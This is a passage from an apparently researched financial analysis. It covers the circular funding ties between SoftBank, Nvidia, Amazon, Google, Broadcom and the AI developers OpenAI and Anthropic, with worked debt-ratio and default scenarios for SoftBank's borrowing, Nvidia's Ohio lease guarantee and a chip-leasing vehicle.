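Accounts differ on whether SoftBank pledged its OpenAI stake as collateral for the OpenAI loan. Mint describes the loan as backed by the stake, as does Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026). Observer, in a later and more detailed account, reports that SoftBank has not pledged the shares but can be required to post cash or repay early if their value falls sharply. OpenAI's ban on unauthorised pledges may explain this arrangement. Without a pledge, a default would not automatically make Goldman Sachs or Apollo an OpenAI shareholder.

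### What SoftBank's debt ratio leaves out

A loan-to-value ratio is debt divided by the value of the assets behind it. A homeowner who owes $300,000 on a $1 million house has a ratio of 30 percent. If the house falls to $600,000, the ratio rises to 50 percent, even though the debt is the same.

SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) limits the company's net debt to 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times and 35 percent in extraordinary ones. The company also promises to hold enough cash to repay two years' worth of maturing bonds. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) reports net debt of ¥10.81 trillion and holdings of ¥83.11 trillion on 30 June 2026, a ratio of 13.0 percent.

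SoftBank subtracts margin loans from both figures, because the lenders can take only the pledged shares and have no further claim on the group. It also counts only half the value of its hybrid bonds as debt, since they have some features of shares. The rating agency S&P includes margin loans. It calculated a ratio of 33 percent for the end of March 2026, compared with SoftBank's 17 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. Reversing SoftBank's main adjustments gives only about 25 percent, so S&P must be stricter on other items too.

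SoftBank would be very unlikely to walk away from the Arm loan, though it is right that it legally could. Its Arm shares were worth ¥53.1 trillion in June, against a loan of ¥3.2 trillion. If Arm's price fell far enough for the lenders to demand more collateral, SoftBank would almost certainly provide the cash rather than give up shares worth much more than the debt. S&P's decision to count the loan is therefore the better guide to what SoftBank would have to pay in a crisis.

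### A 30 percent fall, worked through

Suppose that everything SoftBank owned had lost 30 percent of its value on 30 September 2026, the day before its last $10 billion payment to OpenAI. Its actual ratio that day was 15.9 percent. The rest of the example rests on these assumptions:

- SoftBank's holdings, after it subtracts margin loans, are worth ¥70 trillion. This figure is invented, but it is close to the ¥69 trillion that SoftBank calculated for 5 August.
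- Margin loans and similar borrowing come to ¥7 trillion. This is an estimate, based on ¥4.7 trillion in June plus the larger Arm loan and the Intel deal.
- SoftBank marks down OpenAI as quickly as its listed shares. In practice an unlisted stake usually keeps its old value until the next funding round.
- No lender demands extra collateral, and a dollar costs ¥156.
- SoftBank pays OpenAI the agreed price, although the shares it receives are worth 30 percent less.

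| ¥ trillion | Before the fall | After the fall | After paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All holdings | 77.0 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Margin loans and similar | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Other net debt | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| SoftBank's ratio | 15.9% | 23.7% | 26.4% |
| Ratio with margin loans included | 23.5% | 33.6% | 35.8% |

In this example, SoftBank's ratio is still just under 25 percent after the fall, and the payment to OpenAI pushes it over. SoftBank could bring the ratio back to 25 percent by selling about ¥0.9 trillion ($6 billion) of shares. Its large listed holdings make this possible, though it would be selling into a falling market.

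Refinancing ordinary debt with another ordinary loan would delay repayment but leave the ratio unchanged. If SoftBank borrowed ¥0.9 trillion against its Arm shares and used the money to repay other debt, its reported ratio would fall exactly as if it had sold the shares, but it would still owe the same total. Goto lists such borrowing among the ways to improve the ratio. A reader who looks only at SoftBank's reported ratio could think its debt had fallen when only the type of debt had changed.

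Delaying the payment to OpenAI would have kept the ratio at 23.7 percent, but SoftBank had signed a definitive agreement to pay, and delaying without OpenAI's consent would have risked a lawsuit. SoftBank could also have let the ratio rise. According to the capital-markets publication IFR, Goto said in February 2026 that the debt policy was not a strict covenant, so crossing 25 percent would not by itself put SoftBank in default.

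### Lenders grow warier

Investors came to see SoftBank's debt as riskier in autumn 2026, even as the company kept raising money. In October, insuring $1 million of its debt with a credit default swap (CDS) cost more than $40,000 a year, up from less than $27,000 in January, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. If creditors would recover 40 percent of what they are owed in a default, the October price implies a yearly chance of default of nearly 7 percent, compared with about 4.5 percent in January. At the October rate, the chance of default over five years is almost 30 percent, though that is probably a little high, as most estimates from CDS prices are.

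SoftBank's borrowing costs rose too. In April it paid 8.5 percent on a ten-year dollar bond, its highest rate on such a bond, according to The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan*. In late September it raised $11 billion at close to 10 percent. Business Today's *SoftBank plans $11 billion junk bond sale* (2026) attributes part of the rise in SoftBank's yields to rising yields on US government bonds.

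S&P changed its outlook on SoftBank to negative in March because so much depended on OpenAI, then back to stable in July because Arm's share price had risen. But Arm's shares fell from $354.57 on 30 June to $274.58 on 5 August, which was the main reason SoftBank's holdings lost ¥14 trillion of value in five weeks. Going into autumn, S&P rated SoftBank BB+, which is below investment grade, while the Japanese agency JCR rated it A with a negative outlook.

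### SoftBank's defence

Goto tells critics that SoftBank borrows only within published limits and arranges the money before it announces a deal. If the ratio looks likely to rise, the company can sell shares, borrow against them or issue hybrid bonds. He expects the returns on its investments to exceed the interest, as they did with Arm and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Alex Clavel, who runs the Vision Funds, told The Business Times that debt had not grown as a share of the group's assets. He is right by SoftBank's own measure, which was 16.5 percent in September 2025 and 15.9 percent a year later.

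The record quarter of fundraising also supports Goto's view. SoftBank had until March 2027 to replace $30 billion of short-term debt and did so six months early. A company close to losing its lenders could not have done that, even at 10 percent interest.

His claim that SoftBank can directly control its ratio is weaker. From April to June 2026, new investments raised the ratio by 4.2 percentage points, while the rise in Arm's share price lowered it by 7.6. Without that rise, the ratio would have gone up. Adjusted net debt grew from ¥6.6 trillion in September 2025 to ¥10.8 trillion in June 2026, and a fall in share prices would not reduce it.

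The two-year cash rule also covers less than it appears to, because it excludes bank loans. In June SoftBank had ¥2.3 trillion available, including an unused credit line, against ¥1.5 trillion of bonds due within two years, but it also owed ¥2.6 trillion on the bridge loan alone. OpenAI does not yet produce cash that could pay the interest. The SoftBank group's financing costs were ¥462 billion (about $3 billion) in July to September, according to the German market report *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*.

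### Did trouble at SoftBank reach OpenAI?

SoftBank made all three 2026 payments on schedule. It funded the last, $10 billion in October, with foreign bonds, so the investors who lent to SoftBank in September helped fund OpenAI. There is no sign that SoftBank resold part of its 2026 commitment. It had planned from the start to pass $10 billion of the 2025 round to co-investors.

The 2025 money did come with a condition that let SoftBank cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid in December. This condition was not contagion, because it did not depend on a lender's demand or a fall in Arm's shares. But it meant the non-profit's board had to decide by a deadline who would own and control a frontier developer, with up to $20 billion at stake.

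SoftBank has now paid for its shares, so its failure could no longer deprive OpenAI of promised capital. But the creditors of a failed SoftBank might want to sell its OpenAI stake, which is worth about $110 billion at the last round's price, about eighty times what FTX's estate got for its Anthropic shares. A forced sale of that size could hurt OpenAI's fundraising much more than FTX's sale hurt Anthropic's, though the foundation would still appoint OpenAI's board.

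SoftBank is also becoming OpenAI's landlord. In January 2025 the two companies announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, with the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as the other founding investors. According to press reports at the time, SoftBank and OpenAI would each contribute $19 billion for a 40 percent stake. But Stargate became a name for many projects with different owners. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing one in Milam County, Texas. In August 2026, seventeen SB Energy subsidiaries signed leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about 8 gigawatts of planned capacity, each with an initial term of 20 years.

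OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy, creating a cross-holding. SB Energy has granted warrants as incentives in its data-centre leases. SoftBank valued these warrants at about $6.5 billion in June 2026, and OpenAI is probably the main holder. If SB Energy ran into trouble, OpenAI could lose money on its investment and wait longer for its computing capacity.

SoftBank intends to finance these sites with loans that lenders can recover only from the project. That protects SoftBank's other creditors but makes it easier for SoftBank to abandon a project if its costs rise too much. Between July and September, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its plans to buy power equipment, partly because it could not recover some advance payments. Observer does not attribute the revision to a shortage of money, but the revision shows that SoftBank's building plans can change within months,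 while OpenAI has signed leases for decades.

### Could a fall at OpenAI reach SoftBank's lenders?

With the same assumed ¥70 trillion of holdings and the October payment added, SoftBank's ratio would be 17.7 percent. If OpenAI then lost half its value and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to about 20 percent. Even if the OpenAI stake became worthless, the ratio would reach only about 23 percent. Arm's value affects the ratio more, because Arm made up 60 percent of SoftBank's holdings in June.

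News bad enough to halve OpenAI's value would probably also hurt Arm and SB Energy, which this calculation leaves unchanged. Investors value Arm partly on its prospects in AI data centres, and SB Energy needs OpenAI as a tenant. SoftBank's assets are therefore less diversified than they appear, and the 30 percent fall across all of them may be a more realistic test than the loss of OpenAI alone.

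The lenders behind the $10 billion loan would act first. They could demand cash from SoftBank, and would lose money only if the cash collateral and SoftBank's guarantee both fell short. But the guarantee is less valuable than it looks, because SoftBank would be weakest just when OpenAI's shares had collapsed. Semafor notes that many of these lenders had also financed SoftBank's purchase of the stake, so a bank could lose money on both loans.

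Holders of SoftBank's unsecured bonds, many of them Japanese households, have no shares to seize if SoftBank defaults. SoftBank has sold ¥10.6 trillion of bonds to retail investors since 2005 and redeemed ¥5.4 trillion, which leaves up to ¥5.2 trillion (about $32 billion) outstanding. A household that bought these bonds for the interest may have a sizeable indirect exposure to OpenAI.

For now, the recorded value of OpenAI rarely changes. SoftBank did not change it between April and September 2026, even as listed technology shares swung widely, because no funding round had set a new price. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, SoftBank will be able to sell shares and repay debt more easily. But its lenders will also see a new price every trading day, and a week of falling prices could be enough for them to demand cash.

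## Chip and cloud suppliers that own shares in their customers

SoftBank had to borrow heavily to invest in OpenAI. Nvidia, Amazon and Google have also invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, but their main businesses earn enough to cover most of it, so nervous lenders are less likely to interrupt their funding. The risk comes from also selling chips and computing to these developers, because if a developer failed, its supplier would lose the value of its shares and a customer at the same time.

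### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It would pay in stages, only as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The deal was still unsigned that December, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025). In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's new funding round.

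Little of that $30 billion goes straight back to Nvidia. OpenAI mostly rents computing from cloud companies, and they buy the chips. A second loop is easier to follow. It runs through a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing:

1. Nvidia guarantees part of what OpenAI will owe SB Energy. It has also paid $1.5 billion for SB Energy shares that it will receive later.
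2. SB Energy uses the guarantee to raise money for the buildings.
3. OpenAI rents the buildings for 20 years and has to fill them with Nvidia's chips, with few exceptions.
4. Nvidia earns money on the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in as much as $200 billion, according to Rooprai and Bautzer, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

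Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs. If Huang's forecast is right, Nvidia would earn about $150 billion from the first phase before other expenses, well above the $105 billion it might have to pay under the guarantee. But his forecast is not an order, and OpenAI has yet to find the money for the chips.

### How a $250 billion guarantee became $105 billion

The talks became public in late July 2026. Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing* described a 10-gigawatt project that could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day as investors worried about circular financing. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that the guarantee then shrank from $250 billion to less than $120 billion by 14 August and to $105 billion on 17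 August, when the companies signed.

Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. OpenAI plans to use about 8 gigawatts for computing there, and the 10 gigawatts in the first reports probably included power for cooling and other equipment. If the original $250 billion covered the whole site, it worked out to about $31 billion per gigawatt of computing. The signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts at just under $25 billion per gigawatt. At the original rate, the same capacity would have required $133 billion, so the smaller scope accounts for about four-fifths of the cut. Nvidia has an option to support the other 3.75 gigawatts. If it did so on similar terms, its total exposure would rise to almost $200 billion.

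Dina (2026) argues in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the change in terms matters more than the cut. Nvidia gave a residual value guarantee on OpenAI's lease, like the one Meta gave on its own lease for its Louisiana campus. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

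These protections would be weakest if demand for computing fell. OpenAI would then be most likely to default, SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant or a buyer, and OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little. Dina's headline also separates the buildings from the tenant too sharply, because Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults.

Nvidia is unlikely to owe anything soon. Nvidia (2026) expects to complete the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028, and each guarantee generally starts only when the lease does. Once a lease starts, Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

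SB Energy published the signed guarantee for the first building on 19 November. The public copy omits the deadlines for OpenAI, and then Nvidia, to make up a missed payment. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, also found a clause that lets the landlord sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. The buyer and its bank could then be left with a failed tenant while Nvidia paid the former owner. Perera found no evidence that anyone has used the clause.

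OpenAI depends on this arrangement as much as Nvidia does. SB Energy has told investors that its ability to finance the campus depends largely on Nvidia's guarantee. If Nvidia became more cautious and declined its option, OpenAI might lose the second half of the site or have to pay more for it, even without a default.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and paid about $8 billion in instalments. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon added $5 billion in spring 2026 and committed up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers.

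Amazon has paid Anthropic $13 billion, about an eighth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Even if Amazon invested the full $33 billion, Anthropic would need to get two-thirds of the money from customers or other investors. Amazon is therefore funding only part of its own sales, and it depends on Anthropic to keep earning or raising money for a decade to pay for the rest.

In April 2026, Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $10 billion of it immediately. Anthropic uses Google's cloud, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google and Amazon, another supplier that owns shares in Anthropic, gained little formal control over the company. As of June 2026, Google held about 14 percent under a contract that capped its stake at 15 percent, and Amazon's preferred shares carried no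 votes.

Google will pay the remaining $30 billion only if Anthropic meets certain milestones, which the two companies do not appear to have published. If Anthropic has to reach a revenue target, it could lose the money just when weak sales had left it short of cash, and it would have a reason to release products sooner. If it has to buy a certain amount of computing from Google, the $30 billion would work more like a rebate.

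More is known about the conditions in some similar deals. Nvidia has agreed to buy about $1.5 billion more of SB Energy's shares if SB Energy raises at least that much from selling new shares by 15 May 2027. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares, in stages that depend on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and $35 billion later if certain conditions were met. Press reports at the time mentioned a stock-market listing as one possible condition.

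| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent; still unsigned in December 2025 |
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI, 2026 round | $30 billion | Agreed |
| Nvidia invests in SB Energy | $1.5 billion | Paid |
| Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's Ohio leases | Up to $105 billion | Signed; due only after a default |
| OpenAI's Ohio site brings Nvidia revenue | Up to $200 billion | Huang's forecast |
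| Amazon invests in Anthropic | $13 billion | Paid |
| Amazon invests more in Anthropic | Up to $20 billion | Committed, but the amount may be lower |
| Anthropic buys from Amazon | Over $100 billion in ten years | Committed |
| Google invests in Anthropic, 2026 | $10 billion | Committed for immediate payment |
| Google invests more in Anthropic | Up to $30 billion | Depends on milestones |

### How a developer's valuation raises its suppliers' profits

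A company that owns shares in a private developer usually records them at cost, then changes the value when a new funding round sets a different price. Any increase counts as profit, although the owner receives no cash. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. Its total stake was then worth $74.2 billion on paper, including $42.2 billion in convertible notes. Amazon leaves most gains on those notes out of its reported profit until the notes convert into shares.

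The increase in Anthropic's valuation that produced this gain for its supplier also caused part of Anthropic's $72.4 billion paper loss for the first half of 2026.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been less open about its gains. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company, which press reports identified as Anthropic. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. A 14 percent stake would have gained about $80 billion in value over that period, but this is an estimate, not a profit Alphabet reported.

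Nvidia's gains came from a wider set of companies. In the six months to 26 July 2026, it made $23.7 billion on its shareholdings, about 17 percent of its pre-tax profit. The holdings grew from $40 billion to $99 billion in that time, mainly because Nvidia bought more. In its note on private holdings, Nvidia reports a total of $47.9 billion but does not break it down by company, so readers cannot tell how much is in OpenAI.

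A fall in valuations would reverse these gains. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, Amazon's stake was worth an estimated $135 billion to $160 billion. If Anthropic's value halved, Amazon would lose $68 billion to $80 billion on paper, close to its 2025 operating profit of about $80 billion. Alphabet would lose about $68 billion. Neither company would have to pay out any cash, and Amazon's stake would still be worth at least five times what it had paid. If all Nvidia's shareholdings halved in value, it would lose about $50 billion, or roughly ten weeks of its recent operating profit.

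Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, a bad quarter for its shares can lower Amazon's and Alphabet's reported profits in the same quarter.

Losing a large customer would probably hurt a supplier more than writing down its shares in that customer. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects AI developers to provide about a quarter of the company's business next year. Nvidia has promised its own suppliers $279 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion one quarter earlier. If developers cut their orders, Nvidia could still owe much of that money.

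### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with demand for AI or any customer's finances, and returned on 23 November. His absence therefore gives some evidence of how closely these companies' shares move together.

In early trading on 12 November, CoreWeave's shares fell 14 percent, Nebius's about 21 percent and a fund of neocloud shares 13 percent, according to Business Today's *Nvidia shares crash over 10% after Jensen Huang's exit*. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy its chips. TeraWulf, whose site will house computing for Anthropic, fell 7 percent and Oracle 3 percent. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom rose, so investors had not simply turned against AI. Many seem to have decided that companies close to Nvidia would suffer without Huang. When he came back, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent and those of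 CoreWeave and Nebius also surged, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

The size of these share price moves is a poor measure of how strong the links are. Nebius had published disappointing forecasts that morning, and neocloud shares tend to swing more than the market because the companies carry so much debt. Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell as much as 14.3 percent during the day but closed 4.3 percent lower, at a value of $4.01 trillion. dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Talfahrt geht weiter* (2026) notes that Nvidia's shares had been under pressure since early October, weeks before the first reports about Huang.

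Nvidia lost far more value in the days after the resignation than on the day itself. The rebound on 23 November added about $950 billion, according to Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia*, so the company must have been worth about $3 trillion beforehand. Its value had therefore fallen by roughly another quarter in six trading days, during which Nvidia also published its quarterly results. The rebound brought its value almost exactly back to its 12 November close. Huang's absence probably explains much of the fall, but share prices alone do not show how much was due to other news.

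Falling share prices do not show that a loss passed from one company to another. There is no sign that Huang's resignation caused a customer to miss a payment, a lender to call in a loan or a developer to lose access to computing power. Anthropic listed on the stock market a week after he resigned, which suggests that the shock did not stop it from raising new money.

A change in Nvidia's willingness to finance others would be better evidence of contagion. Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar* reports that on 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees". A stricter policy could have affected OpenAI through the Ohio option. But Huang, who had long defended these deals, returned six days later, and it is unclear whether the review changed anything.

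### Can the suppliers absorb a loss?

Nvidia defends its support for developers and neoclouds by arguing that they have plenty of customers but lack the credit ratings to sign long leases or borrow cheaply. Guaranteeing land, power and buildings secures sites for Nvidia's chips, much as its advance orders secure memory. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), managers said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100 percent in the following year, but that limited supply would hold it to about 70 percent. Kress added that Nvidia could put its platform to other uses if a partner changed its plans.

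Outside analysts accept part of this argument. Gary Tan of Allspring told DW that shared ownership can align the interests of chip makers, cloud companies and developers, and so help new technology spread. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Reuters that some circular financing was inevitable in a field with so few companies, though she thought investors were right to worry. Nvidia made an operating profit of $117 billion in six months, so it could survive the failure of one developer.

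The argument against these deals is that they expose the strongest companies to the same risks as the weakest. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their telecoms customers in the late 1990s, and when those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assessed the current deals in November 2026. It said that large companies might absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, but that their exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

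Nvidia's balance sheet listed $91 billion of liabilities in July 2026. Including the Ohio deal, it had also given guarantees of up to $108.5 billion, promised up to $36 billion for capacity at neoclouds that buy its chips, and signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass on to others. These three commitments total about $165 billion. Nvidia will probably never pay most of that, because it pays on the guarantees only if another party defaults, and it owes the neoclouds less as other customers use the capacity.

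Kress's argument about other uses holds if one developer fails while the rest are still short of chips. Nvidia could then sell the chips elsewhere, and SB Energy would have a good chance of finding a new tenant. The argument fails if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because other customers would be cutting back too. Nvidia's order book is evidence that such a slump had not begun by August 2026, but one could still come during the 20-year Ohio leases.

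## The $35 billion vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic

In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led about $35 billion of lending to a special-purpose vehicle that buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and the chips are their collateral. Apollo (2026) called the deal the largest private financing ever.

### Who owns the chips and who lent the money

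The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI calls the SPV AI XPV Platform, while Channel Insider's *Google Anchors $200 Billion AI Financing Push for Anthropic’s TPU Buildout* calls it Compute SPV. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese financial news article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the SPV is owned by Atlas SP Partners, a lending business within Apollo. Atlas put in $800 million, and lenders promised the other $34.5 billion.

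| Rank | Amount | Return | Who provides it | Does Broadcom cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 senior notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |
| Shares in the SPV | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP Partners | No |

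The owner provided just over 2 percent of the funding, compared with about 10 percent at Meta's Hyperion campus. Chips probably lose 2 percent of their value within months of delivery, so the lenders depend almost entirely on Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's support. One Apollo business owns the SPV and another lends to it. Athene sells annuities, so people saving for retirement are helping to pay for Anthropic's chips.

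In June, lenders promised the SPV $35 billion to buy about a million TPUs. Channel Insider reports that the SPV paid the full amount that month, but the lenders are providing the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027. Lending in stages keeps the debt in line with the collateral. It also put off some investors because they earn less on money they have promised but not yet lent, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

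Capacity attributes most of the deal's design to Anthropic's lack of a credit rating at the time. The Paypers adds that investors did not get early access to Anthropic's accounts. Senior lenders could study Broadcom's accounts instead. Junior lenders, who had no such protection, charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders.

Epoch AI treats that gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth, because part of it compensates the junior lenders for being repaid last. On the A2 notes, the gap comes to $660 million a year. If the junior lenders expected to recover nothing in a default, the gap implies that they put the chance of one at just under 3 percent a year, or about 13 percent over the five-year lease. Like an estimate from a CDS price, this probably overstates the risk.

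### Which guarantee covers what

Early accounts disagreed about who guaranteed what. Djouad (2026) wrote in *The AI infrastructure financing loop* that Google guarantees Anthropic's lease payments. The Paypers reported that Broadcom promised to cover interest. According to 董, Broadcom covers whatever the senior lenders are still owed after the SPV sells the chips.

Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that it has agreed to back "the customer's lease obligations" over five years, up to a maximum of $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and either would reduce what it owes. Although Broadcom formally guarantees the rent, in practice it also guarantees the chips' resale value, because the less they sell for, the more it pays.

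The cap is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying rent before the last racks arrive.

Google's guarantees cover the buildings. Its support for Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner is one of five such guarantees, for data-centre projects that have borrowed about $15.2 billion to house Anthropic's chips. Djouad describes this support correctly elsewhere in the article, so the error seems to come from merging the two financings. Google later backed some of Anthropic's own building leases. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google agreed to support four data-centre leases and the related power contracts at a Texas campus, in return for about 20 percent of the project.

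Broadcom and Google therefore guarantee different debts, but Anthropic's failure could trigger both guarantees. Fluidstack relies on Anthropic's money to pay its landlords, so Google could owe those landlords at the same time as Broadcom owed the chip lenders.

### If only Anthropic defaults

Suppose the SPV owes $35 billion: $30 billion in senior debt and $5 billion in junior debt. Anthropic stops paying, nobody takes over the lease, and the SPV sells the chips for $14 billion, or 40 percent of the debt. The example ignores legal costs and anything the SPV might recover from Anthropic.

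1. Atlas loses its $800 million.
2. The senior lenders take the whole $14 billion from the sale, which leaves them $16 billion short.
3. Broadcom pays them the $16 billion.
4. The junior lenders get nothing and lose $5 billion.

Broadcom owes money only if the chips sell for less than the senior debt, so the junior lenders lose everything before Broadcom pays anything. As long as Broadcom can pay, the senior lenders would lose at most $1 billion, because of the cap on Broadcom's payment, even if the chips were worthless.

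Broadcom could afford $16 billion. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the three months to 3 May 2026, so it could cover the bill with less than five months of cash at that rate. But it has since made a second, larger promise. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that Blackstone and three banks agreed in October to provide $63 billion to another SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding and what the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If that SPV were fully funded and its chips also sold for 40 percent of the debt, Broadcom would owe about $20 billion more. The two bills together would take about ten months of cash.

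Broadcom may also have lent Anthropic money by then. CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes an agreement under which Broadcom, or a partner it chooses, will buy up to $42 billion of convertible notes. Anthropic can use the money to pay rent on TPUs. The interest rate is 9 percent, but UA.News reports that it rises to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. These loans could postpone a default by helping Anthropic through a bad year, but Broadcom would have more to lose if Anthropic defaulted anyway. After a default, Anthropic might not be able to use the loans to pay what it owed.

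### What the chips might fetch

Nobody knows whether 40 percent is realistic. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, points out in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster AI chips displace older ones every two or three years and that used chips have no established price. TPUs may be harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that they suit a narrower group of users, which makes it riskier for an owner to count on finding another customer.

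How much lenders recover also depends on when the default happens. If rent repaid the debt in equal steps over five years, the SPV would owe $21 billion after two years. Selling the chips for 40 percent of that debt would raise $8.4 billion, about 24 percent of what they cost. A recovery that sounds poor on the first day of the lease could be reasonable by the third year if the rent repays the debt faster than the chips lose value.

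Google is the obvious buyer, since it already runs its own services on TPUs. It could also take over some of the buildings, because its agreement at Lake Mariner lets it assume Fluidstack's lease. While computing is scarce, Google or another developer might pay well over 40 percent. Anthropic might also keep the chips. A bankrupt company can usually keep leased equipment if it catches up on the rent, and Anthropic would need at least some of these chips to serve its paying customers.

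### If several developers default at once

A wider slump would remove most of these protections. Hepp warns that if several large developers failed to pay, many chips could reach the market at once and push prices down. Google would have less use for extra TPUs, and Broadcom would be losing orders when the guarantee payments came due. Broadcom's five largest end customers account for about 45 percent of its revenue.

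Suppose the chips now sell for only 20 percent of the debt. Broadcom owes this SPV's senior lenders $23 billion, but it also faces claims from other SPVs and can pay only half.

| $ billion | Anthropic alone | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Debt outstanding | 35 | 35 |
| Proceeds from the chips | 14 | 7 |
| Junior lenders' loss | 5 | 5 |
| Broadcom owes | 16 | 23 |
| Broadcom pays | 16 | 11.5 |
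| Senior lenders' loss | 0 | 11.5 |

The senior lenders lose 38 percent of their money on notes that had investment-grade private ratings. If A1 and A2 rank equally, the banks lose about $2.3 billion, and Athene and the other A2 investors lose the remaining $9.2 billion. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis, whose guarantees were weakest in the conditions that triggered them.

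The assumption that Broadcom pays only half may be too pessimistic. Broadcom also has a large software business, which made an operating profit of $5.6 billion in the quarter to May and does not depend on AI chip sales. The bond insurers had no comparable second business. Broadcom could probably borrow against its software profits to meet a $23 billion claim, if it faced no other claims.

Broadcom may face many more claims, however. The June deal pays for a little over one gigawatt of computing, but Apollo designed it as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up* names OpenAI among the intended users. If Broadcom gave similar support to all 20 gigawatts, its guarantees could approach $600 billion, though they would not all peak together and it has guaranteed a smaller share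 of the October deal. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. The lenders protected by these guarantees all depend on Broadcom.

### Where the debt appears in the accounts

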